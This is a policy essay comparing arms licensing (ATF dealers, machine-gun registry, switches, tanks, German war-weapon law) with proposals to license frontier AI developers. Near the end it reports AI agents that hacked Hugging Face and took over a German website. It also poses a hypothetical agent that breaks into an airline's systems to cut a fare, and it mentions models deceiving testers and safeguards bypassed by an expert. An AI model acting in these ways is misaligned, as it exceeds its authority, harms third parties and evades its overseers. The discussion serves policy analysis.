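A 2021 killing in Connecticut shows both the value and the limits of the system. ProPublica reports that the pistol came from a shop in North Carolina, more than 600 miles away, where somebody had bought it six days earlier. Investigators used the serial number to trace it to the shop and found camera footage of the buyer. They eventually uncovered a ring whose leader had obtained more than 100 guns through other people, and he went to prison for over ten years. Connecticut requires gun buyers to get a permit first, but its law couldn't prevent a purchase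 in another state.

### Losing the licence

If a licence holder wilfully breaks the rules, ATF can revoke the licence after giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The figures below come from ATF's fact sheet for 2025 and its *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025).

| | Fiscal year 2024 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Active firearms licences | 128,690 | 127,739 |
| Licensed firearms manufacturers | 20,578 | 21,367 |
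| Investigators who inspect licensees | 857 | 722 |
| Compliance inspections | 9,696 | 8,472 |
| Inspections that found no violations | 5,207 | 4,604 |
| Recommendations to revoke | 195 | 83 |

At the 2025 rate, ATF would inspect the average firearms licence holder once every fifteen years, although about two-fifths of the holders are collectors rather than businesses. The most common violation was a late, incomplete or inaccurate record of guns coming in and going out. ATF inspects explosives businesses far more often, with 3,304 compliance inspections in 2025 for 8,955 licences and permits. It found no violations in 83% of those inspections, compared with 54% for firearms. More frequent inspections may encourage better behaviour, but the two trades are too different for these figures to prove it.

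The number of revocations depends heavily on who is in office, though the legal standard, a wilful violation, did not change between 2019 and 2025. ATF revoked fewer than 50 licences a year from 2019 to 2021. In June 2021 the Biden administration announced that dealers who wilfully broke the law would lose their licences, and revocations rose to 181 in 2023 and 183 in 2024. Even then, ATF revoked the licences of only about 2% of the dealers it inspected. The Trump administration ended the policy in 2025 and invited dealers who had lost their licences to reapply. Revocations that year fell to 56, according to Smoking Gun, a site that campaigns for gun control.

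Dealers complained that the stricter policy punished clerical mistakes. One told ProPublica that his violations included filling in forms for elderly customers with shaky handwriting. A retired ATF agent worried that friction with dealers would lead to fewer tip-offs about suspicious buyers, which are among the agency's best leads. Supporters replied that the policy closed lawless shops and frightened others into complying.

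Crime figures can't settle this argument yet. Homicides fell after 2021, but criminologists give several reasons, including the end of the pandemic's disruption. They also kept falling in 2025, after the policy had ended. Trafficked guns can take about three years to turn up at a crime scene, so any harm from weaker enforcement may not be visible for some time.

### The machine-gun registry

The strongest evidence for licensing comes from the National Firearms Act, which Congress passed in 1934 after the gang violence of Prohibition. It covers machine guns, silencers, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and "destructive devices", which include bombs and large-calibre guns.

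A manufacturer has to register each of these weapons with ATF. An owner who wants to sell a machine gun to another private person must first apply for permission. The buyer submits fingerprints and photographs and goes through a background check, as the Congressional Research Service's *The National Firearms Act and P.L. 119-21* explains. The transfer is also taxed at $200, roughly the price of a Thompson submachine gun in 1934. Congress has never raised the tax, and in 2025 it abolished it for everything except machine guns and destructive devices. The seller has to keep the gun until ATF approves the transfer, and the same steps apply to every later sale. The state therefore knows who is supposed to have the weapon now, as well as who bought it first. In October 2026 ATF took an average of only four days to process an individual's electronic transfer application, according to its *Current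 Processing Times*.

In 1968 the Supreme Court ruled in *Haynes v. United States* that the government couldn't punish people for failing to register illegal weapons, because registering would have forced them to incriminate themselves. ATF says the decision made the 1934 Act "virtually unenforceable". Congress fixed the law later that year by removing the duty to register a weapon already held illegally. It also left owners no way to register such weapons, so they can't make an illegal machine gun legal by registering it late.

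In 1986 Congress froze the civilian supply of machine guns. Private people can still buy and sell those lawfully registered by 19 May that year, but only government bodies and the licensed businesses that supply them can have newer ones. Dinan (2026) reports in the Washington Times that legal automatic weapons have since become prohibitively expensive for an average citizen.

ATF's registry held about 2.38 million machine guns in June 2025, of which about 235,000 could be transferred to private individuals. The total includes police weapons, dealers' samples, guns that have left the country and war trophies that no longer fire. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that errors in the registry made it less reliable for inspecting dealers, but found no evidence that anyone had been punished because of them.

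Registered machine guns almost never appear in murders. GunCite, an old gun-policy website, lists at least two homicides with legally owned automatic weapons since 1934. The source is weak and the true number may well be higher, but it would have to be much higher to change the conclusion. Americans own close to 400 million guns and commit roughly 15,000 gun homicides a year. If people killed with transferable machine guns at the same rate per gun, there would be about nine such homicides every year.

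Registration may not be the only reason these guns are rarely used in crimes. Somebody who can spend tens of thousands of dollars on a collector's item is unlikely to use it in a robbery. But price can't be the whole explanation, because GunCite's count also covers the 52 years before the freeze, when new machine guns were legal to buy and inflation had made the $200 tax fairly small. The checks probably stopped some dangerous people from buying the guns, and knowing that the state had their fingerprints probably discouraged the remaining buyers from misusing them.

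### Switches

A conversion device, or "switch", is a small part that turns a semi-automatic gun into an automatic one in seconds. American law counts the part as a machine gun even before anyone installs it. ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* reports that the agency traced 658 suspected devices from crimes in 2019, 148 in 2020 and 5,816 in 2023. Some of the increase is because police have become better at recognising them. But tracing also misses many devices. *States take a different approach to getting ‘switches’ off the streets* (2026), from the gun-violence news site The Trace, reports that ATF recovered more than 31,000 between 2019 and 2023, nearly three times as many as it traced.

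Almost none of these devices has a lawful owner in the registry, so checking registered owners more carefully wouldn't help. The 1934 system depended on automatic weapons being difficult to make, but people can now 3D-print a switch. A 24-year-old in Ohio made and sold more than 80 devices before he went to prison.

Some states have responded by regulating the pistols that the devices fit. California has banned the sale of certain easily converted pistols since 1 July 2026, according to NSSF (2026), the gun industry's trade association. NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, objects that these are lawful and very popular guns and that Glock, the best-known maker, neither produces switches nor promotes illegal conversion. The objection is reasonable about blame, but if a state can't find the people who make the switches, changing the pistol may be its only practical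 option. Legislators would have a similar choice with an AI model that is harmless as sold but dangerous after a cheap modification.

### What researchers have measured

Most research on gun licensing concerns licences for buyers. The federal government has required gun makers to hold licences since 1938, so researchers have no unlicensed state to use as a comparison. Rules for buyers vary more, and in 2019 nine states and Washington, D.C. required a licence to buy a gun (Haxel, Connecticut Public, 2019). Researchers at Johns Hopkins University argued that these licences prevented more deaths than background checks alone. A buyer who has to apply to the police may be less willing to lie, or to buy a gun for somebody else, than one who fills in a form at a shop.

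The simplest studies compare gun deaths in a single year between states with and without a law. These studies are common but weak, because states with strict gun laws also differ from other states in wealth, policing and gun ownership. A better method is to follow the same states before and after a law changes. Hoch, Nabel and colleagues (2026) note in *Development of the RAND State Firearm Law Database and Supporting Materials* that fewer researchers have done this, partly because of problems with the historical data on state laws.

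Most of the attention has gone to two changes, Connecticut's introduction of a handgun permit law in 1995 and Missouri's repeal of its own in 2007. The Johns Hopkins researchers compared Connecticut with a combination of other states, weighted to match its earlier homicide trend, and treated the later gap as the law's effect. In a 2020 study, they estimated that the Connecticut law had reduced gun homicides by about 28% through 2017, and that Missouri's repeal had increased them by about 47%.

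These would be very large effects, and there are reasons for caution. An earlier Johns Hopkins study put the reduction in Connecticut at 40% over the first ten years, so the estimate depends a good deal on the period and method. Each estimate also comes from only one state. Killings in St Louis rose sharply after 2014, when police were in crisis following the shooting of Michael Brown in nearby Ferguson, and a statistical model can't easily separate the effect of that crisis from the effect of the repeal. Still, deaths fell after one state introduced a permit law and rose after another abolished one, which is harder to explain as coincidence than either result alone.

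The research institute RAND has reviewed this literature repeatedly and published the fifth edition of its review in January, at the end of a ten-year project (RAND, 2026). RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies* (2020) found "limited" evidence that requiring buyers to have a license reduces suicides among adults. The 2024 edition of the review found limited evidence that it may also reduce mass shootings (The Trace, 2024). RAND calls evidence "limited" when at least one sound study finds a significant effect and no equally strong study contradicts it (RAND, *Effects of Concealed-Carry Laws on Violent Crime*, 2020).

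Licensing gun buyers probably saves some lives, though nobody can say with confidence how many. There is no comparable estimate for licensing gun makers, and a regulator who licensed AI developers would be copying the part of gun law that researchers have been least able to test.

### Who may make a tank, and who may own one

The United States builds its M1 Abrams tanks in Lima, Ohio. The government owns the plant, and General Dynamics Land Systems, a private contractor, runs it. The Army is the main customer. Foreign governments such as Poland and Taiwan have also bought Abrams tanks, normally by signing an agreement with the American government, which then places the order with the company. General Dynamics can't sell tanks to whoever pays most, and it would need an export licence to sell directly to a foreign government.

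Ownership gives the state much more control than a gun licence does. The state can decide how many tanks to build, what goes into them and when production stops, without having to prove that anyone broke a rule. Ownership also makes the state responsible for keeping the plant open. In 2012 the Army's chief of staff, Raymond Odierno, told Congress that the Army didn't need more new tanks for the time being. Congress kept paying for them anyway, partly to protect the workforce and suppliers.

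Federal law lets Americans own a tank with a working main gun, although Noah Smith, in Noahpinion, uses one as his example of a weapon they may not own. A gun with a bore wider than half an inch is generally a destructive device, and the Abrams tank's gun has a bore of 120 mm, or nearly five inches. Owners must register destructive devices (Federal Register, 2026), but the 1986 freeze applies only to machine guns. A private person can therefore own a working tank gun after a background check, ATF approval and a $200 tax, unless state law forbids it. Each explosive shell normally needs its own registration and another $200 tax. A ranch near Uvalde, Texas, lets paying visitors fire tank guns.

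Smith is closer to the truth about modern tanks. The obstacle to owning one is that nobody will supply it, rather than a law against having it. The Army doesn't sell working Abrams tanks to the public, and most of the tanks that reach collectors are old ones with disabled guns.

Germany licenses tank makers. Its constitution says that nobody may make, transport or sell weapons designed for war without the federal government's permission, and the War Weapons Control Act of 1961 sets out how to get it. The Act lists the weapons it covers, including tanks, combat aircraft and missiles. A company needs permission to produce anything on the list and further permission to transfer or transport it. It must also keep a register of the war weapons it holds. Unlicensed production normally carries a prison sentence of one to five years.

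German officials must refuse a licence if the weapons might be used in a war of aggression, if production would breach the country's treaty obligations, or if the applicant is unreliable. Even an applicant who passes these tests has no right to a licence. The government can revoke one at any time, though it may have to pay compensation. ATF, by contrast, must issue a gun maker's licence to anyone who meets the conditions. The German arrangement is workable for companies that mostly sell tanks to governments and already depend on official goodwill. It would be far more disruptive for a company with millions of private customers, who would need to know the product would still be available next month.

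### The gun makers' legal shield

An American gun maker with a licence is not usually liable for what criminals do with its products. Cities began suing the industry in the late 1990s over the costs of gun violence, and in 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. It blocks most civil suits against makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. The main exceptions are for a company that:

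- sells a gun to somebody it has reason to believe will misuse it;
- knowingly breaks a law on the sale or marketing of guns, and thereby causes the harm;
- makes a defective gun that injures somebody during normal use; or
- breaks a contract or warranty.

Families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 used the second exception to sue Remington. They argued that the company had broken Connecticut's consumer law by advertising its rifle for violent, military-style use, and its insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. Mexico accused Smith & Wesson and other companies of helping traffickers supply the cartels, but in 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Act barred the suit, because Mexico hadn't plausibly shown that the companies aided illegal sales. Baltimore and Maryland are now suing Glock, accusing it of helping illegal machine guns spread.

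Supporters of the liability shield say that a company shouldn't go bankrupt because a stranger used its lawful product to commit murder. But because of the shield, gun makers have less reason than carmakers to redesign a product that people keep misusing. The licence doesn't make up for this, since ATF doesn't ask whether a safer design was possible. AI developers could be licensed without a similar shield, though they would have an obvious interest in asking for one.

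### What licensing depends on

Licensing is easier to enforce when there are few manufacturers, but the United States has always had many gun makers. ATF has 722 investigators for more than 21,000 manufacturers and tens of thousands of dealers, too few to watch them closely. The Lima tank plant is much easier to supervise. In this respect, frontier AI looks more like tanks than guns, at least while only a few companies can afford the largest training runs.

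Controlling demand seems to matter more than licensing makers. The same agency regulates pistols and machine guns, and it uses serial numbers and background checks for both. But licensed businesses transferred at least 106.8 million guns to the public between 2017 and 2023, by the Justice Department's estimate, and private owners could often pass them on without telling anyone. Machine-gun owners need approval for every transfer, and no new machine guns have entered the civilian market since 1986. The results for machine guns have been far better. The government controls demand for tanks even more tightly, because it is the main buyer and chooses the others. Frontier AI has few developers to watch but a mass market of customers, and licensing only the developers would leave that market much as it is.

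Licensing also works only if officials can track the object and few people can copy it. Control weakens quickly when copying becomes cheap, even if every copy is illegal, as happened with switches, the small devices that make semi-automatic pistols fire automatically.

Finally, licensing depends on there being a human user to screen or punish. Background checks and prison sentences could stop or deter some people who want to misuse an AI system, but, like most arms law, they would do nothing about loss of control over the system.

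## Licensing AI developers

American and European companies don't need permission to train or release an AI model. They have to publish safety plans, report some accidents and, in Europe, answer to a regulator that can order changes after release. In the second half of 2026, members of Congress proposed much stricter bills, one of which would require a company to get approval for each new frontier model.

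### What developers must do today

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

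No official decides whether a model is safe. A company could comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. The fine is also small, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all the requirements. The state mostly gains earlier notice of accidents and the power to hold companies to their plans.

New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, is similar but stricter in places. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and repeat violations can cost $3 million. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban, which was the only part of the bill that resembled a licensing test. Illinois also has a law on frontier AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus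 around this approach, in which developers publish and follow their own safety frameworks.

The EU AI Act gives officials more power. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 operations in training, or of learning that it will. The company must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the company still decides when to release the model, and withdrawing it does little good if people have already downloaded the weights.

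The American federal government relies on AI developers to cooperate voluntarily. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give officials up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes a later accord between the White House and the leading companies as nonbinding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

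These requests may have more influence than their legal form suggests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A company that wants federal contracts, or fears a hostile White House, has good reason to wait for approval it doesn't legally need. Such an informal licence has no published test, deadline or appeal.

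China comes closest to licensing AI by law. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public have generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. Under a 2024 technical standard, a service must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. Hundreds of services have registered, so a government can run a system like this on a large scale. But much of the test concerns political content, and a model could pass it and still be very good at hacking into banks' computer systems.

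### The bills in Congress

Three serious bills were on the table in early December 2026. All of them would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

| | Before release | Who tests the model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | The government can block a dangerous model, but the company needs no approval | Independent organisations | House bill without a Republican sponsor |
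| MONITOR Act | The company needs the government's approval | Independent organisations | Senate bill |
| SAFE AI Act | The model must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | Government evaluators inside the company | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

A licence and a power to block differ most when officials do not act. If the regulator is short of staff, a licensing rule delays harmless models because developers must wait for approval, while a power to block lets dangerous models through because developers can proceed unless the regulator objects. American gun law lets a licence applicant go to court if officials have not decided within 60 days. An AI licence would also need a deadline, and Congress would have to decide whether an application still pending at that point is approved or refused.

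The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. The draft would have introduced federal oversight in return for overriding many state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it harmful on balance because it overrode so much state law. The narrower version introduced in July would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported it. That version also included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment. Trahan's revised bill drops the override of stronger state laws, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor.

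A separate Senate draft from September combined a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models and an override of state laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Within three months, none of the leading bills included the override. This benefited the states and anyone who doubts that Congress will get the rules right the first time. Companies lost the prospect of a single set of national rules, which had been their main reason to support federal law.

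Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to a weapons licence, because a company may not release an advanced model without official approval. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy wrote the SAFE AI Act draft, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three even though it is not built around a licence. Its tests would apply before a model's internal use as well as its release. The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require a company to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

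Most of the SAFE draft would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the computation needed for a given ability falls to about a fifteenth in that time. By the time the standards took effect, many smaller companies might be able to afford an ability that only the largest could afford when the bill passed.

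In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would instead ban artificial superintelligence, as Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*. The term usually means AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. Under a ban, officials would not have to judge whether a particular superintelligent system is safe, but they would still have to predict whether a training run would produce one, since catching the developer afterwards might be too late.

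None of these proposals is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one, when Democrats will control both chambers. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto whatever Democrats pass. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may cooperate.

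### One model, two licences

Suppose a company called Heron earns $600 million a year and plans to train a new AI agent. The agent will turn out to be very good at finding security flaws in software and fairly good at biology.

Under a firearms-style licensing system, Heron applies for a licence before it builds anything. Its directors submit their fingerprints, an investigator interviews them and visits the office, and Heron receives its licence about 60 days later. The licence lasts three years and covers every model the company makes in that time. Heron gives each model an identifying number, keeps records of which customers receive copies, and reports any theft within 48 hours. To issue the licence, the official needs to know who runs the company, whether any of them has a disqualifying criminal record, and whether the business has premises, but not what the agent can do.

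Most of this would be cheap and achieve little, but the theft rule would improve on current law. Under SB 53, the theft of a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a thief copied Heron's model, that part of the law would not require Heron to tell California until somebody was hurt. The June federal draft would have dropped the requirement of harm, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

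Under the MONITOR Act, an independent organisation tests the agent after the company finishes it. Suppose the testers report three things. The agent finds 40% of the flaws in a sample of banking software. Its safeguards stop most attempts to misuse it, but an expert got round them after 30 hours. The agent also gives a beginner some help with biology laboratory work, though the testers disagree about how much.

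The Commerce Department official must now decide whether to approve Heron. If a rival's public model already finds 35% of the flaws, refusal protects almost nobody. If the best public model finds only 5%, refusal might prevent a wave of break-ins, but it would also keep the agent from banks that want to repair their systems before a similar one appears elsewhere. The official might approve it for banks only, but then somebody would have to verify that each applicant is a bank. Thirty hours of expert work may be a strong defence against teenagers but a very weak one against a foreign intelligence service.

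A gun-licensing official never weighs any of this. Licensing an AI developer is more like approving a medicine, except that a medicine's dose and patients are known in advance. Approval at release may also come too late to prevent loss of control, because Heron's staff could by then have been using the agent for months, with access to the company's own code. The SAFE draft would address this by having models tested before internal use.

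### What counts as safe enough

Critics of licensing argue that officials have no standard of safety to apply. An engineer can calculate the load on a bridge, and a drug regulator can compare patients who took a medicine with patients who didn't, but nobody can calculate the chance that an AI agent will help cause a disaster next year. Without a standard, an official can grant or refuse a license for bad reasons, and a court would struggle to judge whether the decision was justified.

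A regulator could require the developer to argue that its model is safe, as British regulators do with operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The operator writes a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the installation is safe enough for a particular use, and the regulator checks it for flaws. Officials don't need to set one numerical threshold for every model, and a company with an unusual design can explain why its safeguards suit it. However, the method only works if the regulator can find the flaws, and an AI company knows its own model far better than the regulator does. AI developers also have very little data on models that deceive their testers, while nuclear engineers have decades of data on valve failures.

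Another option is for officials to refuse Heron's agent a license only if tests show a named danger that its safeguards don't contain, such as a large improvement in a beginner's chances of making a pathogen. They then wouldn't have to certify that the agent is safe in general. This is a more reasonable job for an agency, and it leaves most models alone. But it would miss dangers that nobody had thought to name, and many people who worry about loss of control expect such dangers.

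The lack of a standard is therefore a serious objection to a law that demands proof of safety, but a weaker one to a law that lets officials act on specific bad test results. That is a reason to start with a law based on bad results and let the regulator extend it as the tests improve.

Any of these laws would need staff to enforce it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposal for mandatory assessment before release and concluded that the requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The institute also questioned the plan to build a private testing industry, arguing that government testing could be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier companies. An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to watch than ATF does, so the number of companies is unlikely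 to overwhelm it. Hiring would be a bigger problem, because candidates could earn several times as much at the companies they would inspect.

### Does a licence still matter if others can build the model?

Licensing was a popular idea in 2023. In May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied within weeks that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. They argued that the cost of building a model of a given ability was falling, so a government that wanted to keep dangerous models from spreading would eventually have to police almost everyone with computers. They also warned that licensing would leave a few companies supplying everybody, so a single flaw could appear in thousands of products at once.

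The first part of this argument has held up well. Costs have continued to fall, and the leading companies have only a short lead. Parekh's *AI* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that the American frontier companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom more than a year ahead of China. If the United States refused Heron a licence, a foreign competitor might offer something similar within a year. A licence therefore can't work like plutonium controls, which are meant to keep a material out of the wrong hands permanently.

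A delay can still be valuable. Banks, for example, could spend those months using Heron's agent to repair their software before criminals had anything like it. The benefit depends on whether defenders can use the time. A year is long enough to fix a great deal of software, but probably too short to build vaccine factories.

Events since 2023 have weakened the rest of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor were mainly concerned with misuse and the spread of models to bad actors. Irwin reports that in 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and others took over a German website and used it as a message board for one another. OpenAI officials reportedly knew about the German incident for weeks without disclosing it. Failures like these can begin inside a leading company, with agents that nobody else has. A regulator doesn't need to control every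 computer to require that company to test its agents first, or to report when they break out. The same behaviour may well appear later in cheaper models that nobody licenses, but by then other people will at least know about it.

### Amodei's plan

Anthropic's chief executive set out a five-part proposal on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

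1. A company assesses the risks every time it starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and it discloses serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or private organisations that they license, test each model for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government can block a release, and it can also block training or internal use.
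3. Outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees.
4. A company has to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it uses a much more capable model to help build the next one.
5. The law limits how fast abilities advance across the industry, by holding back models whose safety and security have not kept pace.

The second part lets officials block a model but does not require a licence for every model. Amodei wants officials to follow a well-defined administrative process when they use this power, to avoid what he calls "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Parekh notes that the evaluators in the third part resemble bank supervisors, some of whom work full-time inside the largest banks. Amodei rejects a general pause because he believes that people can build AI safely, that its benefits are large, and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

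The waiting period is the newest idea and has no real counterpart in arms law. It addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. How much it would slow a company down depends on how much better the new model is at research than the old one, because staff can go on using the old one while they wait. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast, a wait of *W* days sets the company back by *W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days:

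| The new model makes research | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days lost | 10 days lost | 15 days lost |
| Twice as fast | 7 days lost | 30 days lost | 45 days lost |
| Ten times as fast | 13 days lost | 54 days lost | 81 days lost |

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. METR found in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). That figure covers all the help from AI, and a single new model presumably adds much less, so the top row is probably the most realistic for now. A 14-day wait would then set Anthropic back about two days. The rule is meant for a situation in which AI has taken over most of the research, and it would matter far more then.

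In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) argues that Anthropic's 14-day wait is absurdly inadequate. He compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop the car. For the sake of argument, he supposes that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of models. Six 14-day waits would add up to twelve weeks, while six 90-day waits would add up to nearly a year and a half, which might be enough time for a government to notice and respond. Anthropic has so far chosen a much shorter wait than its chief executive recommends for everyone.

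Enforcing the waiting period would be easier than judging safety, but still awkward. An inspector can check when training ended and whether researchers used the model afterwards, if the company keeps accurate logs. It is harder to decide which research the waiting period covers. Anthropic exempts safety and security work from its own, but a tool that finds faults in training code helps with safety and also speeds up development of the next model. Someone also has to decide how much better than its predecessor a model must be for the waiting period to apply.

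Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. He considers six weeks a substantial sacrifice in such a close race. He argues that voluntary steps can't be enough because a single company that defects can put the public at risk. This risk from a single defector is also the usual argument for licensing arms makers.

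### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, says Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself. A licence that costs every company the same is a heavier burden on small ones, and a start-up may be unable to pay for the evaluators, lawyers and months of testing that Anthropic can afford.

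Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei told critics Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down the frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or level of spending on training. These exemptions are a good answer to the simplest version of the charge that licensing protects large companies from competition. The United States also licenses gun makers and still has thousands of them, so a licence with modest conditions evidently doesn't have to produce a monopoly. However, a gun maker's licence is cheap largely because nobody tests the gun for safety.

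State laws set no minimum revenue for their basic duties, but the June federal draft would have exempted every company with revenue of $50 million or less, according to FPF. A revenue test could miss a laboratory like Safe Superintelligence, which was founded in 2024 and raised billions of dollars from investors before it had a product to sell. Such a laboratory might be training models as powerful as Heron's, and a law that also measured spending would cover it.

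A company can also capture regulation by asking for too little of it. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act. He argued that it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder, and that passing it could use up the chance to pass anything stronger. Six weeks later Amodei was calling for a power to block training and for states to remain free to set stricter rules.

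The October draft is better evidence of capture than the November essay, because the company was showing it to legislators. But it suggests a different remedy from the one Sacks favours. If Anthropic's influence makes the rules too weak, Congress should write stronger ones without its help rather than abandon regulation, which would give all the companies what the least careful of them want.

### Who pays when a model does harm

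The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This fills a gap in most arms law, which is written on the assumption that a person fired the weapon. Suppose Heron sells its agent to a travel agency, and the agent breaks into an airline's computers to get a cheaper fare, though nobody at Heron or the travel agency told it to. Under ordinary negligence law, the airline would normally have to show that somebody had been careless, which is difficult when the evidence is inside Heron's data centre. Taken at face value, the SAFE rule would make Heron pay because its agent did something nobody intended.

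Under strict liability, AI companies would have to pay for damage their systems caused however careful they had been, as people who use explosives usually must. This would be close to the opposite of the protection that Congress gave gun makers in 2005. Unlike a licence, it would also give companies a reason to look for dangerous behaviour that no official had thought of. However, a careful company might have to pay for an accident that no known method could have prevented, and some companies would respond by withholding useful agents.

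Amodei prefers fault-based liability, under which AI companies would pay when they failed to take reasonable care, and obeying the safety law would not protect them from a lawsuit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that any new federal law must preserve liability but doubts that liability is enough on its own. A court can take no more from a company than the company has, so once the possible damage exceeds that amount, the threat of a lawsuit gives the owners no further reason to prevent a bigger disaster.

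## Inspecting the factory and testing the product

Once a company has its licence, officials still have to check what it makes. Under weapons law, inspectors visit the plant and track what enters and leaves it, and testers fire the product to find out whether it works. An AI regulator could probably inspect plants about as well as an arms inspector does. Testing a model is much harder, because a test reveals less about a model than about a gun.

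### Plants that are hard to hide

The best precedent for inspecting AI companies is a 1987 arms control treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. From 1988 to 2001, up to 30 American inspectors at a time lived next to the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived next to a rocket plant in Magna, Utah. Votkinsk still made a permitted long-range missile, part of which closely resembled part of a banned one, so the Americans measured the containers that left the factory and X-rayed some of them. The inspections could work without trust between the two governments because a missile is too large to smuggle out of a factory and the inspectors had a physical way to tell the permitted missile from the banned one.

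AI depends on two kinds of facility, the factories that make the chips and the data centres where the chips train and run models. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that both are good places to inspect because large clusters of chips are much easier to detect than data or algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, only a few firms, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design AI chips, and only a few, such as TSMC, Intel and SMIC, can manufacture them. Inspectors would therefore have far fewer chip companies to watch than ATF, which licenses more than 21,000 gun makers.

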